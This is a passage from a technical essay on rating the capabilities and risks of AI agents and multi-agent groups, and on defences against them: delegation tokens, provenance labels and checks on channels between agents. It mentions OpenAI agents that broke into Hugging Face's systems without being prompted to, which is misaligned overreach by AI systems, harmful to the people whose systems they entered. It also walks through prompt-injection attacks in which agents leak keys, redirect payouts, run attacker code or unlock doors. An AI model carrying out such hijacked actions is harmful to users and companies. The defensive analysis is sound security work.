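These checks shouldn't depend on whether the agent handles untrusted content. Clinton treats the agent-specific risk as near zero if an agent takes in nothing that an attacker could plausibly write or alter. That is reasonable for prompt injection, but it underestimates the risk of mistakes and overreach. The payment agent could misread a genuine invoice, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems were not following a stranger's instructions.

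*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) offers a way to act on the second check. It gives each tool a low, medium or high risk level and a set of authorisations. Read-only tools are low and need no authorisation. Tools that send, delete, share, pay or update are medium or high, and the agent can't see them until the required authorisations are in place. If αᵢ is the set that tool i needs and sₜ is everything established by step t, the condition is:

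αᵢ ⊆ sₜ

For the email assistant, αᵢ might contain the owner's approval of a recipient, and the sending tool would stay hidden until the owner gave that approval. This works only if the harness records the approval without relying on the model, because a hijacked model could generate a false one.

The severity of the worst outcome should determine how much protection an action gets. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) bases its four tiers on the likely consequences of failure. It places human-reviewed drafting in the low tier and code deployment in the high tier, where the damage is significant but recoverable. Above that is a critical tier. A "high" in this scheme differs from a high capability grade, so a company that uses both should name the scheme each time. Arthur similarly places agents that move funds in its most critical tier, even if they have no shell.

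With these findings recorded, the email assistant's entry would read "medium, private data, irreversible sending". A research agent with no private files and a tool that can only fetch pages would be just "medium", and the payment agent would be "low, irreversible payments".

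## Why one agent's capability should not pass to another

When two agents work together, capability can pass between them in two senses. One agent can receive the other's tools and permissions, as a helper does if it inherits everything from the agent that started it. A reviewer can also give one agent the other's grade because the two can exchange messages, although the new grade does not change what the agent can do.

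Suppose the company adds a support agent, which reads customers' complaints and reports bugs for the coding agent to fix. The support agent gets a low grade because it can't run programs or contact outside addresses. The coding agent can do both, so it gets a high grade.

### The confused deputy

In 1988 Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, told a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory named SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics in a file in SYSX, so Tymshare gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory. The directory also held the company's billing records. The accident took four steps:

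1. A user ran the compiler and named the billing file as the place for debugging output.
2. The compiler passed that name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing.
3. The operating system found that the compiler had a licence for SYSX and allowed it.
4. The compiler wrote over the billing records.

The user had no licence to write in SYSX, but the compiler did. Hardy points out that the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong only when Tymshare granted the licence. A simple check would not have fixed it. The compiler couldn't refuse to write to other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. It could have refused the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

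The compiler had permissions from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which one to use. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities in the older sense of unforgeable tickets. The compiler would have its own ticket for the statistics file, and the user would give it a ticket for the output file. A user who couldn't write to the billing file would have no ticket for that file to give the compiler.

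Even if Tymshare had let the compiler write only to the statistics file, a user could still have named that file and destroyed the statistics. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) gives a simplified version of the story in which the compiler is supposed to have access to the billing file, and the fault is that it uses this access for the wrong purpose.

### A low-grade agent with a high-grade deputy

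The coding agent can become a confused deputy in the same way. A hostile customer writes a complaint that asks whoever fixes the bug to put a key from the repository's settings into a web address and open it. The support agent copies this request into its bug report. The coding agent reads the report and requests the page. Its harness confirms that the coding agent has a fetch tool and sends the request, so the key leaves the company. The support agent had no permission to read the repository or open the page, but its message led the coding agent to do both.

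An agent is a worse deputy than the compiler in one respect. The compiler received the file name separately from its own instructions, while the support agent's report enters the same context window as the owner's instructions.

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of three common software projects for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All three control which tools an agent has, but by default none checks the values in each call, such as the account that will receive a payment, against a policy that blocks anything unauthorised. The paper lists handoffs between agents as one route by which hostile text can reach an agent.

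In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain's default code carried out a request to redirect payouts to an attacker's account. Mellafe Zuvic's control, ScopeGate, blocked the same request because the account wasn't on a list the operator had written beforehand. It also blocked all 29 unauthorised requests from an attacking model that could read the reasons for each refusal. These tests are limited evidence for ScopeGate because one independent researcher ran them on his own design. The gap in LangChain's default code is easier to confirm because anyone can read that code.

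The same paper summarises tests of 27 models, in which cheaper models attempted the attacker's action in 60% of trials on average and flagship models in 19%. Both groups had high outliers, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for the averages. The difference still matters for helpers because companies can save money by running them on cheaper models, a benefit that Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* lists for Claude Code. A company may therefore use its most easily fooled model to read strangers' text.

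### What a helper should receive

Hardy's story supports two rules. A helper should get only the permissions its task needs, and a request should be subject to the same limits as whoever made it.

Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* illustrates the first rule with two Unix commands that copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, `cp` receives two file names and has to open the files itself, so it needs access to every file the user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and hands them to `cat`, which needs access to only those two. Unix still runs both programs with all of the user's access, but `cat` could do its job with far less.

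Suppose the coding agent starts a helper to read the date library's documentation. If the helper inherits all of the agent's tools, it can edit and run code while reading a stranger's web page, so it gets a high grade. It would get a low grade with only a fetch tool restricted to a documentation site that passes the test for limited reach. The page's author could still mislead this restricted helper but couldn't make it run a program.

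The helper's answer still goes back to the coding agent and may contain hostile text. According to Anthropic, Claude Code scans a helper's final message for text that imitates its own control markers and neutralises any it finds. It leaves the rest of the message unchanged, so an ordinary sentence asking for a harmful action would get through. Restricting the helper's tools limits what it can do directly, but the coding agent also needs protection from the helper's answers.

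The second rule is harder to apply. A strict version would stop the coding agent from using any tool that the support agent lacks. The coding agent then couldn't run tests to fix a reported bug, so sending it bug reports would be pointless. In Hardy's more precise solution, the compiler uses its own permission for its own work and the user's permission for whatever the user names. The coding agent could likewise run tests with its own permission. If a bug report named a file or web address, the harness would check whether the support agent was allowed to use it. The support agent can't contact outside addresses, so the harness would refuse the customer's page. This requires the harness to track where each address came from without relying on the model.

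Permissions can also pass by accident. Miller and colleagues explain that most capability systems keep permissions separate from ordinary data, so a program that can send text can't necessarily send a permission. But agents often work with passwords and keys, which are text. An agent that can read a password can put it in a message, and the recipient can then log in with it. A company can prevent this by keeping credentials in the harness, where no model can read them.

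### What helpers inherit in current products

Products differ in what they pass to a helper. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, a developer can list the tools that a helper gets. The helper cannot use an unlisted tool, because that tool is not in its session. If the developer omits the list, the helper gets every tool available to helpers, so a reviewer should treat a missing list as a broad grant of tools. Even when the developer has defined no helpers, the main agent can start a general-purpose one unless the developer switches that option off.

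Claude Code's built-in helpers for exploring code and planning can't use its writing and editing tools. All its built-in helpers inherit the permission rules of the conversation that started them.

According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool policy*, helpers always lose several tools that affect the wider system, including those for scheduling jobs and messaging other sessions, and ordinary settings can't restore them. Helpers also inherit the limits of the agent that requests them, so an agent that can't run commands can't start a helper that can. Inheriting limits is safer than inheriting tools because it can only reduce what the helper can do.

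An OpenClaw operator can make an exception by naming the receiving agent in a setting called "delegateToolsTo". In OpenClaw's example, an intake agent that can't run commands or edit files passes work to a coding agent that can. The coding agent can't transfer the exception to a third agent. If the operator later withdraws the exception, OpenClaw blocks further actions that depended on it but doesn't undo those already under way.

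In Docker's agent software, a helper agent inherits the safety mode of the active session. Docker's *Permissions* describes four modes, from "strict", which asks the user about every tool call unless a rule allows it, to "autonomous", which runs nearly everything without asking. If the user has chosen "autonomous" for the main agent, the helper also runs in that mode, even if its own configuration file says "strict". This doesn't change either agent's capability grade, but it removes a check that the helper's author may have expected. Docker warns that its permissions help to prevent accidents and are not a security boundary for untrusted agents.

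NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in sandboxes, passes nothing between sandboxes. According to NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox enforces individual least-privilege policies per agent* (2026), each sandbox has its own policy for files, processes and network access. Credentials are also separate unless someone deliberately gives two sandboxes the same ones. This is the clearest separation of the four, though NVIDIA is describing its own product. A sandbox created without a policy gets a default one, so the reviewer still has to read that default. The separation is only between sandboxes, so two agents in the same sandbox would share its policy.

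### How AgentCap checks a chain of delegation

These defaults cover a helper's starting permissions. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that also checks each tool call, including calls by a helper's own helpers. An agent must state its purpose before using a tool, and a policy engine outside the model decides whether to allow the call. If the engine allows it, the engine issues a signed token that works only for that agent, in that session, for one action on one resource. The token expires soon and permits a set number of calls. A separate gateway checks the token before the call reaches the tool.

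An agent can delegate its token to a helper. If a is the action, r the resource, b the number of calls, e the expiry time and d how many more times agents can pass the permission on, the helper's token (marked ′) must satisfy:

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

Suppose the coding agent has a token for five page requests to the documentation site, with d = 2. It could give a helper two requests with d = 1, and that helper could give a second helper one request with d = 0. The second helper could not pass its request on. None of them could use the token for github.com, because the resource has to stay the same.

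When the last helper uses its token, the gateway works back through the chain. At each step, it checks that the token has a valid signature, stays within its parent's limits, and has not been revoked. Finally, it checks that the policy engine signed the original token. If any check fails, the whole chain is invalid, so revoking the coding agent's token also stops both helpers.

AgentCap automatically revokes all of an agent's tokens and confines it when its trust score falls below 0.3. Each agent starts with a score of 0.8 by default and loses 30% of its current score after each suspicious event, so three in a row bring the score to 0.8 × 0.7³ ≈ 0.27, below the threshold.

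One weakness of the delegation rule is that a helper gets the same resource as its parent. If the parent's token covers a whole repository, the parent can't delegate just one folder to the helper. The policy's author has to define the smaller resource in advance. The condition on the number of calls also compares each helper only with its parent, so by itself it would let an agent with five calls give five to each of three helpers.

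AgentCap's most useful defense against the confused deputy is its check on where values come from. A policy can mark an argument, such as the recipient of a payment, as sensitive. AgentCap then rejects a value for that argument if it appears only in untrusted text. In the bug report example, this would block the customer's web address if the policy marked addresses as sensitive and the support agent's reports as untrusted. The attack would succeed if whoever wrote the policy trusted those reports because they came from a colleague's agent.

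Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two sets of prompt injection tasks, AgentDojo (949 attacked cases) and InjecAgent (1,054). They wrote the AgentDojo policies from the tool and task descriptions and froze them before the tests.

| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Change in tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | −3.1 points |
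| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | −11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | −5.9 points |

These reductions are large, but each condition was run only once. The remaining attacks succeeded because they only needed a false answer, because the policy didn't protect some arguments, or because it didn't label some untrusted fields. The last two causes are gaps in the policy, so the results depend on writing it carefully.

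The table has little information about delegation, which the researchers tested separately. In two controlled scenarios, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated permissions or reuse them in an unrelated session. The checks follow fixed rules, so this is good evidence that the software handles those nine cases correctly, but it doesn't show how the system would handle attacks its designers hadn't thought of. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, since checking a three-level chain took a median of about 0.15 milliseconds.

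### What happens when grades spread along links

A reviewer might still want to raise the support agent's grade because it can send requests to an agent with a high grade. The simplest way would be to give each agent the highest grade among itself and the agents it is linked to, and repeat until no grades change.

Suppose ten agents work in a chain, each exchanging messages with its neighbours. The first reads complaints and the tenth fixes code. Only the tenth can run programs and contact any website, so it alone starts with a high grade. If Lₜ(i) is the grade of agent i after t rounds, the rule is:

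Lₜ₊₁(i) = max(Lₜ(i−1), Lₜ(i), Lₜ(i+1))

The agents at the ends have only one neighbour. After one round, the ninth agent is also high. After nine rounds, all ten are.

The company now has ten high grades and can't tell from them which agent to confine. If it took every tool away from the fourth agent, the grades would stay the same, but closing the tenth agent's network connection would lower all ten. If the company required human approval for every high-grade agent, ten agents would need it instead of one, and people would probably read each request less carefully.

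The owners of the other nine would also lose a reason to limit their agents, since no change they made could lower the grade. In a large company the problem would be worse, because one shared chat channel could link dozens of agents and give them all the same grade.

The rule also ignores the direction of messages. If the tenth agent sent reports to the others but never read anything they wrote, they couldn't persuade it to act, yet the rule would still grade them high. Following only the links through which an agent can make requests would fix this case, but all ten agents in the original chain would still get the same grade because messages there go both ways.

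### Audit and responsibility

Separate permissions make accidents easier to investigate. If a coding agent's helper uses the coding agent's login for a website, the website's log will show the same account for both. An investigator then has to work out from the agents' conversations which one made a request. With separate credentials, the investigator can identify the agent from the log.

The investigator also needs to know who delegated the permission. AgentCap creates an audit record in the same step as it decides whether to allow a call, and puts a reference to that record in the token. It records delegations and revocations in the same log. The investigator should then be able to trace a helper's call back to the original grant. A log added afterwards might miss an event or describe it wrongly.

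Hardy's story shows why a record of grants matters as much as a record of calls. A log of file operations would have shown the compiler overwriting the billing file, so the company might have blamed the compiler's developers. The fault came from the licence, which someone had granted for a good reason but without checking every place where the compiler wrote a file. A useful record would show who granted the licence, when, and for what.

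Grading each agent by its own permissions also makes responsibility clearer. The team that owns the coding agent can remove its test tool or restrict its fetch tool, so that team should answer for the high grade. If the support agent inherited the grade, the support team would have to answer for a decision it didn't make and couldn't reverse.

The support team is still responsible for its part, because it chose to let its agent file reports that the coding agent acts on. It should answer for that link and for what its agent sends. The coding team should answer for accepting the reports and for the checks it applies to them. A single inherited grade would hide which team is responsible for what.

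### Permission and authority

The strongest objection to separate grades is that an agent effectively has a shell if it can direct another agent that has one. If the coding agent runs whatever the support agent asks for, an attacker who controls the support agent can get the coding agent to run programs, even though only the coding agent has the tools. A low grade for the support agent would then be misleading.

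Miller's thesis *Robust Composition* distinguishes permission from authority. Permission lets a program act directly on something. Authority covers every effect the program can cause, including through other programs. In Miller's example, Alice has permission to write to a computer's password file and Bob doesn't, but Alice writes whatever Bob asks her to. Bob therefore has authority to write to the file without having permission. The support agent is in Bob's position if the coding agent carries out any request in the support agent's reports.

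Miller says plainly that authority is what matters for security, and that checking permissions alone is unsafe. He also explains why authority is difficult to work out. Bob's authority depends on who can talk to whom and on how Alice behaves, and nobody can predict the behaviour of every program. A reviewer has to settle for an estimate that is at least as large as the true answer. Miller compares several sets, four of which matter here:

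| Set | Meaning for an agent | How hard to work out | Safe to rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current permissions | What it may do directly now | Trivial | No, because it omits indirect effects |
| Eventual authority (EA) | Everything it will be able to bring about | Not feasible | Yes |
| Estimate from links and some known behaviour (BA) | What it might bring about, given checks that someone can rely on | Possible, with some work | Yes |
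| Estimate from links alone (TA) | What it might bring about if every other program helped | Easy | Yes, but it often raises false alarms |

The last three are related by:

EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

Miller's definitions were informal. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues later proposed formal ones in *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016). *Capability Myths Demolished* uses "authority" more loosely, for a program's ability to access something, so it doesn't draw the same distinction.

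Spreading grades along links is a crude form of the last estimate in the table. It is safe in that it won't miss an agent that can direct the shell-holder, but Miller warns that using such a large estimate means rejecting many acceptable arrangements. Miller and Shapiro explain that reasoning from links alone treats every program as hostile, which leaves out programs whose purpose is to enforce limits.

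Assuming hostility is more reasonable for agents than for ordinary software, because text from a stranger can change what a model does. A reviewer can count a gateway that refuses odd requests by fixed rules as a limit if the agents can't bypass it, but shouldn't count a coding agent that usually refuses them. Without such a check between the support agent and the coding agent, the reviewer should assume that the support agent can make the coding agent do anything it is able to do.

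The objection is right about the danger, but it doesn't justify changing the support agent's grade. A capability grade records an agent's own permissions, which its owner can inspect and change. The support agent's authority also depends on the coding agent's tools and on the checks between the two. If the coding team added a gateway, the support agent's authority would shrink even though the support agent itself hadn't changed. Authority therefore needs a separate calculation that covers the whole group of agents.

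This requires an exception to the inventory's rule about services that forward requests. Another agent might fetch a page on request, as such a service does, but counting this as reach would again spread grades along the links. A reviewer should instead record which agents the one under review can send requests to. The support agent's entry would then read "low, can send requests to the coding agent (high)".

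## Working out what a group of agents can do together

An agent's grade covers only its own tools, so a company that runs several agents also needs to grade what they can do together. Suppose the company replaces its coding agent with two new ones. The coder has a shell in a sandbox with no outbound connections, and the fetcher can open any public web page but can't run programs. Both are graded medium. When the coder needs the date library's documentation, it sends the fetcher a request in ordinary text, and the fetcher replies with what it found.

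### The calculation

1. Draw every agent, with its command execution and network reach, and every channel between them.
2. Mark the mediated channels, on which something other than the agents checks or restricts what passes.
3. Join all the agents that unmediated channels link, directly or through other agents.
4. In each joined set, take the greatest command execution and the greatest network reach, even if they belong to different agents.
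5. Look up that pair in the grading table.

If C is a joined set, and each agent i in it has command execution Eᵢ and network reach Rᵢ, the group's grade is:

G(C) = g(max Eᵢ, max Rᵢ)

The coder has command execution and no reach. The fetcher has open reach and no command execution. There are two ways to combine them, and they give different answers:

- Combining the inputs: g(yes, open) = high
- Combining the grades: max(medium, medium) = medium

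The group should be graded high because a hostile web page could get the fetcher to pass instructions to the coder. The coder could then run a program to collect the company's files and return them to the fetcher, which could send them out in web addresses. Combining the agents' individual grades misses this because a medium grade doesn't show whether an agent can run programs or reach the internet.

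*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes collusion, in which agents combine their powers, from the confused deputy, in which one agent misuses a power that it holds alone. The term collusion comes from research on Android phones. In the paper's example, one app can read a user's Gmail login and another can use the internet, so together they can steal the login. With language models, neither agent has to be malicious, since hostile text can direct both.

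A group's grade can exceed its members' grades only when one agent has command execution, another has open reach, and no agent has both. A reviewer with dozens of agents can therefore start by looking for those two abilities in each joined set.

The high grade applies to the group, and the coder and the fetcher keep their medium grades. The group's entry might read "coder and fetcher: high, because the coder runs programs and the fetcher has open reach". The group's owners can see from this that they could change the shell, the fetch tool or the channel. Like other estimates based on links, the calculation may overstate what a group of cautious agents would do.

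### Which way the messages go

The two directions of a channel carry different dangers. Messages from the fetcher to the coder can bring in hostile instructions, and messages from the coder to the fetcher can take private data out. The company could allow only one direction:

| | Both directions | Fetcher to coder only | Coder to fetcher only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A web page can give the coder instructions | Yes | Yes | No |
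| The coder can run a program that came from the web | Yes | Yes | No |
| The coder's files can leave through the fetcher | Yes | No | Yes |
| An attacker can send orders and see the results | Yes | No | No |
| Group grade | High | Medium | High |

If messages go only from the fetcher to the coder, a hostile page can still make the coder delete files or plant bad code, but the attacker can't collect the files or see whether an order worked. The risk is similar to that of an offline agent that has a shell and reads a stranger's bug report, so the group gets a medium grade.

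If messages go only from the coder to the fetcher, web pages can't hijack the coder. The coder might still send out a secret by mistake, or because of hostile text already in the repository. A hijacked fetcher could also leak whatever the coder had sent it, though it couldn't request more. Data from the coder's programs can reach the open internet, so the group gets a high grade. This arrangement could suit a coder that only has to publish release notes, but not one that needs to look up documentation.

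The calculation can take direction into account. Let R*ᵢ be the greatest network reach of agent i and every agent that its text can get to through unmediated channels. The group's grade is then:

G(C) = max g(Eᵢ, R*ᵢ)

The maximum is over all agents in the set. When every channel runs both ways, each agent's text can reach every other agent, so this formula gives the same grade as the simpler one.

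A channel is one-way only if something outside the agents enforces it. Replies such as error messages and delivery receipts are easy to overlook. If the coder can answer "done" or "failed", each answer carries one bit, so a hijacked fetcher could ask about a secret one bit at a time.

### When a check separates two agents

When a channel connects two agents, the calculation should treat them as separate only if a check on the channel limits what the sender can express. Software that records every message doesn't separate them, because it still delivers free text. Human approval of messages doesn't either, for the same reason that it doesn't lower a single agent's grade.

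A short list of permitted messages works better. Suppose the company lists 20 documentation pages and lets the coder request one by sending a number from 1 to 20. Relay software rejects anything else, and the fetcher returns the page's text. Each request carries at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits, so leaking a 256-bit key would take at least 60 requests. The relay should also limit the number of requests, or a hijacked coder could spell out the key to a hijacked fetcher. With a low limit, a reviewer can reasonably treat the channel from the coder to the fetcher as closed. Pages still flow from the fetcher to the coder, so the group gets a medium grade.

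The same method works for stored data. *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, a set of demonstrations that the security company Trail of Bits released in July 2025, discusses a Google tutorial about weather agents. Trail of Bits recommends letting such agents save only "Fahrenheit" or "Celsius" as the user's preferred unit, so that a hostile page can't save an instruction there.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured how well several kinds of check work. They built a system of six agents that analysed financial documents, and tried 14 kinds of attack on it, with 50 versions of each. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, all from 2024, and the paper reports results for whichever model had the highest attack rate.

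Attacks through messages between agents succeeded in 31% of attempts. Restricting each agent to the tools its role needed stopped agents from using other tools but left the success rate at 31%. Signing each message and recording where its contents came from reduced the rate to 2.8%. This supports checking messages as well as tools, since an agent can pass on a harmful request without using a forbidden tool.

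The size of the reduction is less convincing. The paper argues that injected instructions can't forge a signature, but a signature only proves which agent sent a message, and a hijacked agent's messages carry genuine signatures too. Most of the reduction would therefore have to come from the record of origins. The overall result also looks inconsistent. The paper puts the success rate with all the defences at 4.2%, but its figures for the four categories of attack average about 3.2% when weighted by the number of attacks in each.

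A check can also miss the route an attack takes. In one of Trail of Bits' demonstrations, a second model inspected text from the web for hostile instructions, but the attack got through in the address that the user supplied, which wasn't inspected. The calculation should treat two agents as connected even when a model inspects the messages between them, because hostile text may fool that model too.

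### Channels that nobody declared

Agents can communicate without a messaging tool. A channel exists wherever one agent can write something that another can read:

writes(i) ∩ reads(j) ≠ ∅ ⇒ there is a channel from i to j

To find these channels, a reviewer lists the places each agent can write to and read from, then draws an arrow from one agent to another wherever the first can write to a place the second can read from.

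Suppose the company removes the messaging tool that links the coder and the fetcher, but both agents still use the same project folder. The coder can save a note there for the fetcher to read. Making the folder read-only for the fetcher would block instructions coming in, but the fetcher could still read the coder's data and send it out, so the group still grades high. To prevent that, the company would have to stop the fetcher from reading the folder.

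Memory can connect one session to another. In one of Trail of Bits' demonstrations, a web agent read a hostile page and saved an instruction from it as a user preference. When the user later sent it to a different page, the agent followed the saved instruction and passed code from that page to a code-running agent. Web addresses can also connect sessions, because people and agents carry them from one to the next.

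A new helper may also inherit the memory of the agent that started it. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) warns that hostile instructions and outdated information can spread this way. It demonstrates unrestricted memory inheritance and three related flaws on a standard installation of OpenClaw, and confirms them with models from five more vendors. The flaws therefore seem to come from the software around the model, though the demonstrations don't show how often attackers could use them. In the paper's formal model, a helper can inherit all of its parent's memory, a selected part or none. In the calculation, any inherited free text counts as a channel from parent to helper.

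Shared credentials let agents pass data to each other through other services. If the coder and the fetcher can both log in to the company's internal wiki, the coder can save a draft there and the fetcher can open it. The wiki may be a safe destination for each agent considered separately, since outsiders can't read it, but the fetcher can pass its contents on to them.

Agents can also build their own channels. In another Trail of Bits demonstration, the code-running agent created a web page that the web agent visited, creating a loop between them. The isolated OpenAI agents that set up a message board before the Hugging Face attack did something similar on a much larger scale. A diagram based on the company's design documents would not have shown either channel.

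it-huset's *Hardened Multi-Agent Architecture*, a community guide for OpenClaw users, shows how this works in a real configuration. It divides the work between three agents:

- The main agent receives messages from WhatsApp and other chat services, and can't run programs or browse the web.
- The computer agent runs programs behind a firewall with an allowlist.
- The search agent searches and fetches web pages, and can't run programs or open files.

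The guide's firewall list includes github.com, so the computer agent is graded high by itself. If the owner trims that list until the computer agent's reach is limited, its grade drops to medium. The search agent is also graded medium, because a separate list for fetching pages includes github.com. But the computer agent can send the search agent free text, so the two together are still graded high.

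The guide acknowledges that messages between agents are still the main risk, and its setup filters them. Some of these filters rely on a language model, so they don't separate the agents. The setup also copies one file of credentials to all three agents, which could create further channels. The main agent can still send chat messages, although the guide claims it has no way to leak data because its container has no network connection. Separating the agents does protect the machine somewhat, because someone who hijacks the main agent has to persuade another agent before running anything.

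### What tests of linked agents found

The coder and the fetcher closely resemble agents that researchers have attacked. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman et al., 2025) shows, using several software frameworks, that hostile content can take over communication within a group of agents. An attacker could then run programs on the user's device or steal private data. The attacks succeeded even when the individual agents resisted direct attacks, so one agent's resistance doesn't reliably predict how the group will behave. According to Trail of Bits, they also succeeded when individual agents recognised the hostile text as unsafe.

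The company rebuilt the basic attack with Google's Agent Development Kit, using a coordinating agent that passed work to a web agent and a code-running agent. When the user asked for a summary of a web page, text on the page led the web agent to hand over a task, and the code-running agent ran the attacker's program. In a variation, the web agent loaded private medical records and the code-running agent sent them out. The company reports no success rates, so its demonstrations show only that the attacks are possible.

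Ji and colleagues demonstrated a similar attack in a simulated home. A search agent from an outside developer contained a hidden instruction to have the front door unlocked before each search. It had no tool for unlocking the door, but the framework broadcast its messages to every agent, and the agent that controlled the locks unlocked it. A search agent without the hidden instruction could cause the same harm after reading a malicious web page. Because a broadcast channel connects every agent that listens to it, adding one agent can change the whole group's grade.

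Triedman and colleagues and Trail of Bits published their work in 2025, and vendors have since released newer models. In *From Monoliths to Swarms*, Malla and Siby (2026) come closest to repeating the work on some of them. They gave the same web tasks and the same overall set of tools either to one agent or to a crew of specialists that could delegate to each other. This comparison tests the calculation, which treats a joined crew as one agent with all the tools. If dividing the tools protected the crew, the calculation would exaggerate the danger.

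In one attack, a fake Amazon page tried to collect the user's saved login. In the other, a forum post offered a fix for a checkout error, which was to upload a file containing the keys to the user's current session. The table gives the share of 36 runs in which each attack fully succeeded:

| Model | Fake login, one agent | Fake login, crew | Session keys, one agent | Session keys, crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
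| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 100% | 6% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 69% | 58% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 92% | 75% | 47% |

Dividing the tools among the agents usually raised the attacks' success rate or left it about the same. GPT-5.2 was the exception in both tests. In the session-key test, the researchers examined 26 cases in which GPT crews failed to leak the keys. In 22 of them, the failure had nothing to do with security, because an agent had wrongly concluded that the crew lacked a tool and given up.

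The crew's difficulty with the session keys came partly from lost context. The agent that handled files downloaded the keys and reported back. When another agent later told it to upload the file, its context no longer showed that the file was sensitive. A single agent would have had both steps in its context window.

Malla and Siby also found an attack that works only on crews. Two hostile websites led two agents to delegate a task back and forth until the software crashed. The first site got an agent to reveal its role in the crew, and the second used that role to have the task sent back to it. The crash happened in 83% of GPT-5.2's runs and none of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. The group grade reflects whether a crew can send out information such as an agent's role, but not whether its agents can get stuck delegating to each other.

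None of these crews had a shell, so the experiment can't show how often a newer model would run an attacker's program passed on by another agent. It does support assessing the agents together, since dividing sensitive tools among specialists gave little reliable protection.

### Why distrust should travel with data

Giving the fetcher the coder's shell would add a power that nobody had decided it should have. A label marking data as untrusted should still pass between them, because it describes where the data came from. If the fetcher summarises a stranger's web page, the summary is still based on a stranger's text, so the coder should receive the label with it. The label can only restrict what the coder does, and it doesn't change either agent's tools.

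Microsoft offers an experimental system, FIDES, that tracks such information with labels. Each piece of content has an integrity label, which is trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label. The confidentiality levels, from lowest to highest, are public, private and "user identity", which covers personal data and credentials. A tool can label each item it returns, or its developer can set one integrity label for everything it returns. If neither is done, the result gets the combined labels of the tool's inputs.

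When the software combines labels, the most restrictive one wins:

- trusted + untrusted = untrusted
- public + private = private

Suppose the company extends these labels to messages between the coder and the fetcher:

1. The fetcher opens a documentation page, and the software labels the text untrusted and public.
2. The fetcher writes a summary, which gets the same labels because the page was in its context window.
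3. The software delivers the summary with its labels, so the coder's context becomes untrusted.
4. The coder opens a private file in the repository, so its context also becomes private.
5. The coder tries to send the fetcher a web address. The software blocks the message because the fetch tool accepts only public data.

A tool that publishes code could also refuse to run in an untrusted context, which would stop the web page from influencing a release. These checks follow fixed rules, so they work even if neither model recognises the attack. They would also have helped in the session-key test, because the file would have kept its private label after the agent lost track of its contents.

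Microsoft's guide describes labels within a single agent, so a company would have to add the third step. If the company forgot, a message that arrived as ordinary unlabelled content would count as trusted and public. Unlabelled tool results count as untrusted and public by default. Microsoft describes this default as failing safely, which is true for integrity but not for confidentiality. If a developer forgets to label a source of private files, the software treats the files as public, and the confidentiality check won't stop them from being sent out.

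FIDES can also hide untrusted text from the main model by giving it only a reference to the text. A separate model with no tools reads and summarises the text. The summary stays untrusted, because hiding an instruction from the main model doesn't make the values in the text safe. Ji and colleagues showed this with CaMeL, a system that plans its actions from the user's request alone. A homeowner asked it to let in her daughter, whose ID was in a message. Planted text in the message supplied the attacker's ID instead, so the system followed its original plan but let in the attacker. Trail of Bits had called controls like CaMeL's the most promising defence, but this attack shows the risk of relying on a fixed plan.

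Ji and colleagues' system, SEAgent, follows data between agents. It builds a graph of each task as it runs, with an arrow for every tool call, result and message. Before a tool runs, software outside the models compares the path so far with a list of forbidden patterns. One forbidden pattern is any path from an unfiltered outside source to a tool that makes important changes, however many agents are in between. For example, if an agent reads a text message containing an instruction to have another agent uninstall an app, SEAgent finds the path from the message to the uninstall tool and blocks the call.

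No attack on SEAgent succeeded in the researchers' tests, which covered prompt injection, poisoned databases, untrusted agents and confused deputies. But the researchers themselves wrote the forbidden patterns for most of these attacks, and SEAgent allows any action that matches no pattern, so a new kind of attack could succeed. SEAgent is also designed on the assumption that agents overreach only when hostile text prompts them. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without such a prompt.

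Labels have a practical drawback because they spread. In a chain of ten agents that pass messages to each other, one customer's complaint could eventually make all ten contexts untrusted, much as one high grade could spread to all ten agents. Unlike a grade, a label lasts only as long as the text it describes. A company can start a new session without the complaint, after which the agents can use their tools normally again. SEAgent clears its graph and the agents' contexts after each round, then restores only the earlier material that the next request needs, along with that material's history.

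Strict rules can still block ordinary work. If the coder can't run programs after reading a web page, it can't test a fix based on the date library's documentation. The company could let it run tests in a disposable sandbox and block only the tools that publish code or change the build server. Microsoft also lets a person approve a blocked action, but warns that the approval request shows little of the reasoning behind the block. Hiding text requires a second model call and leaves the main model working from summaries.

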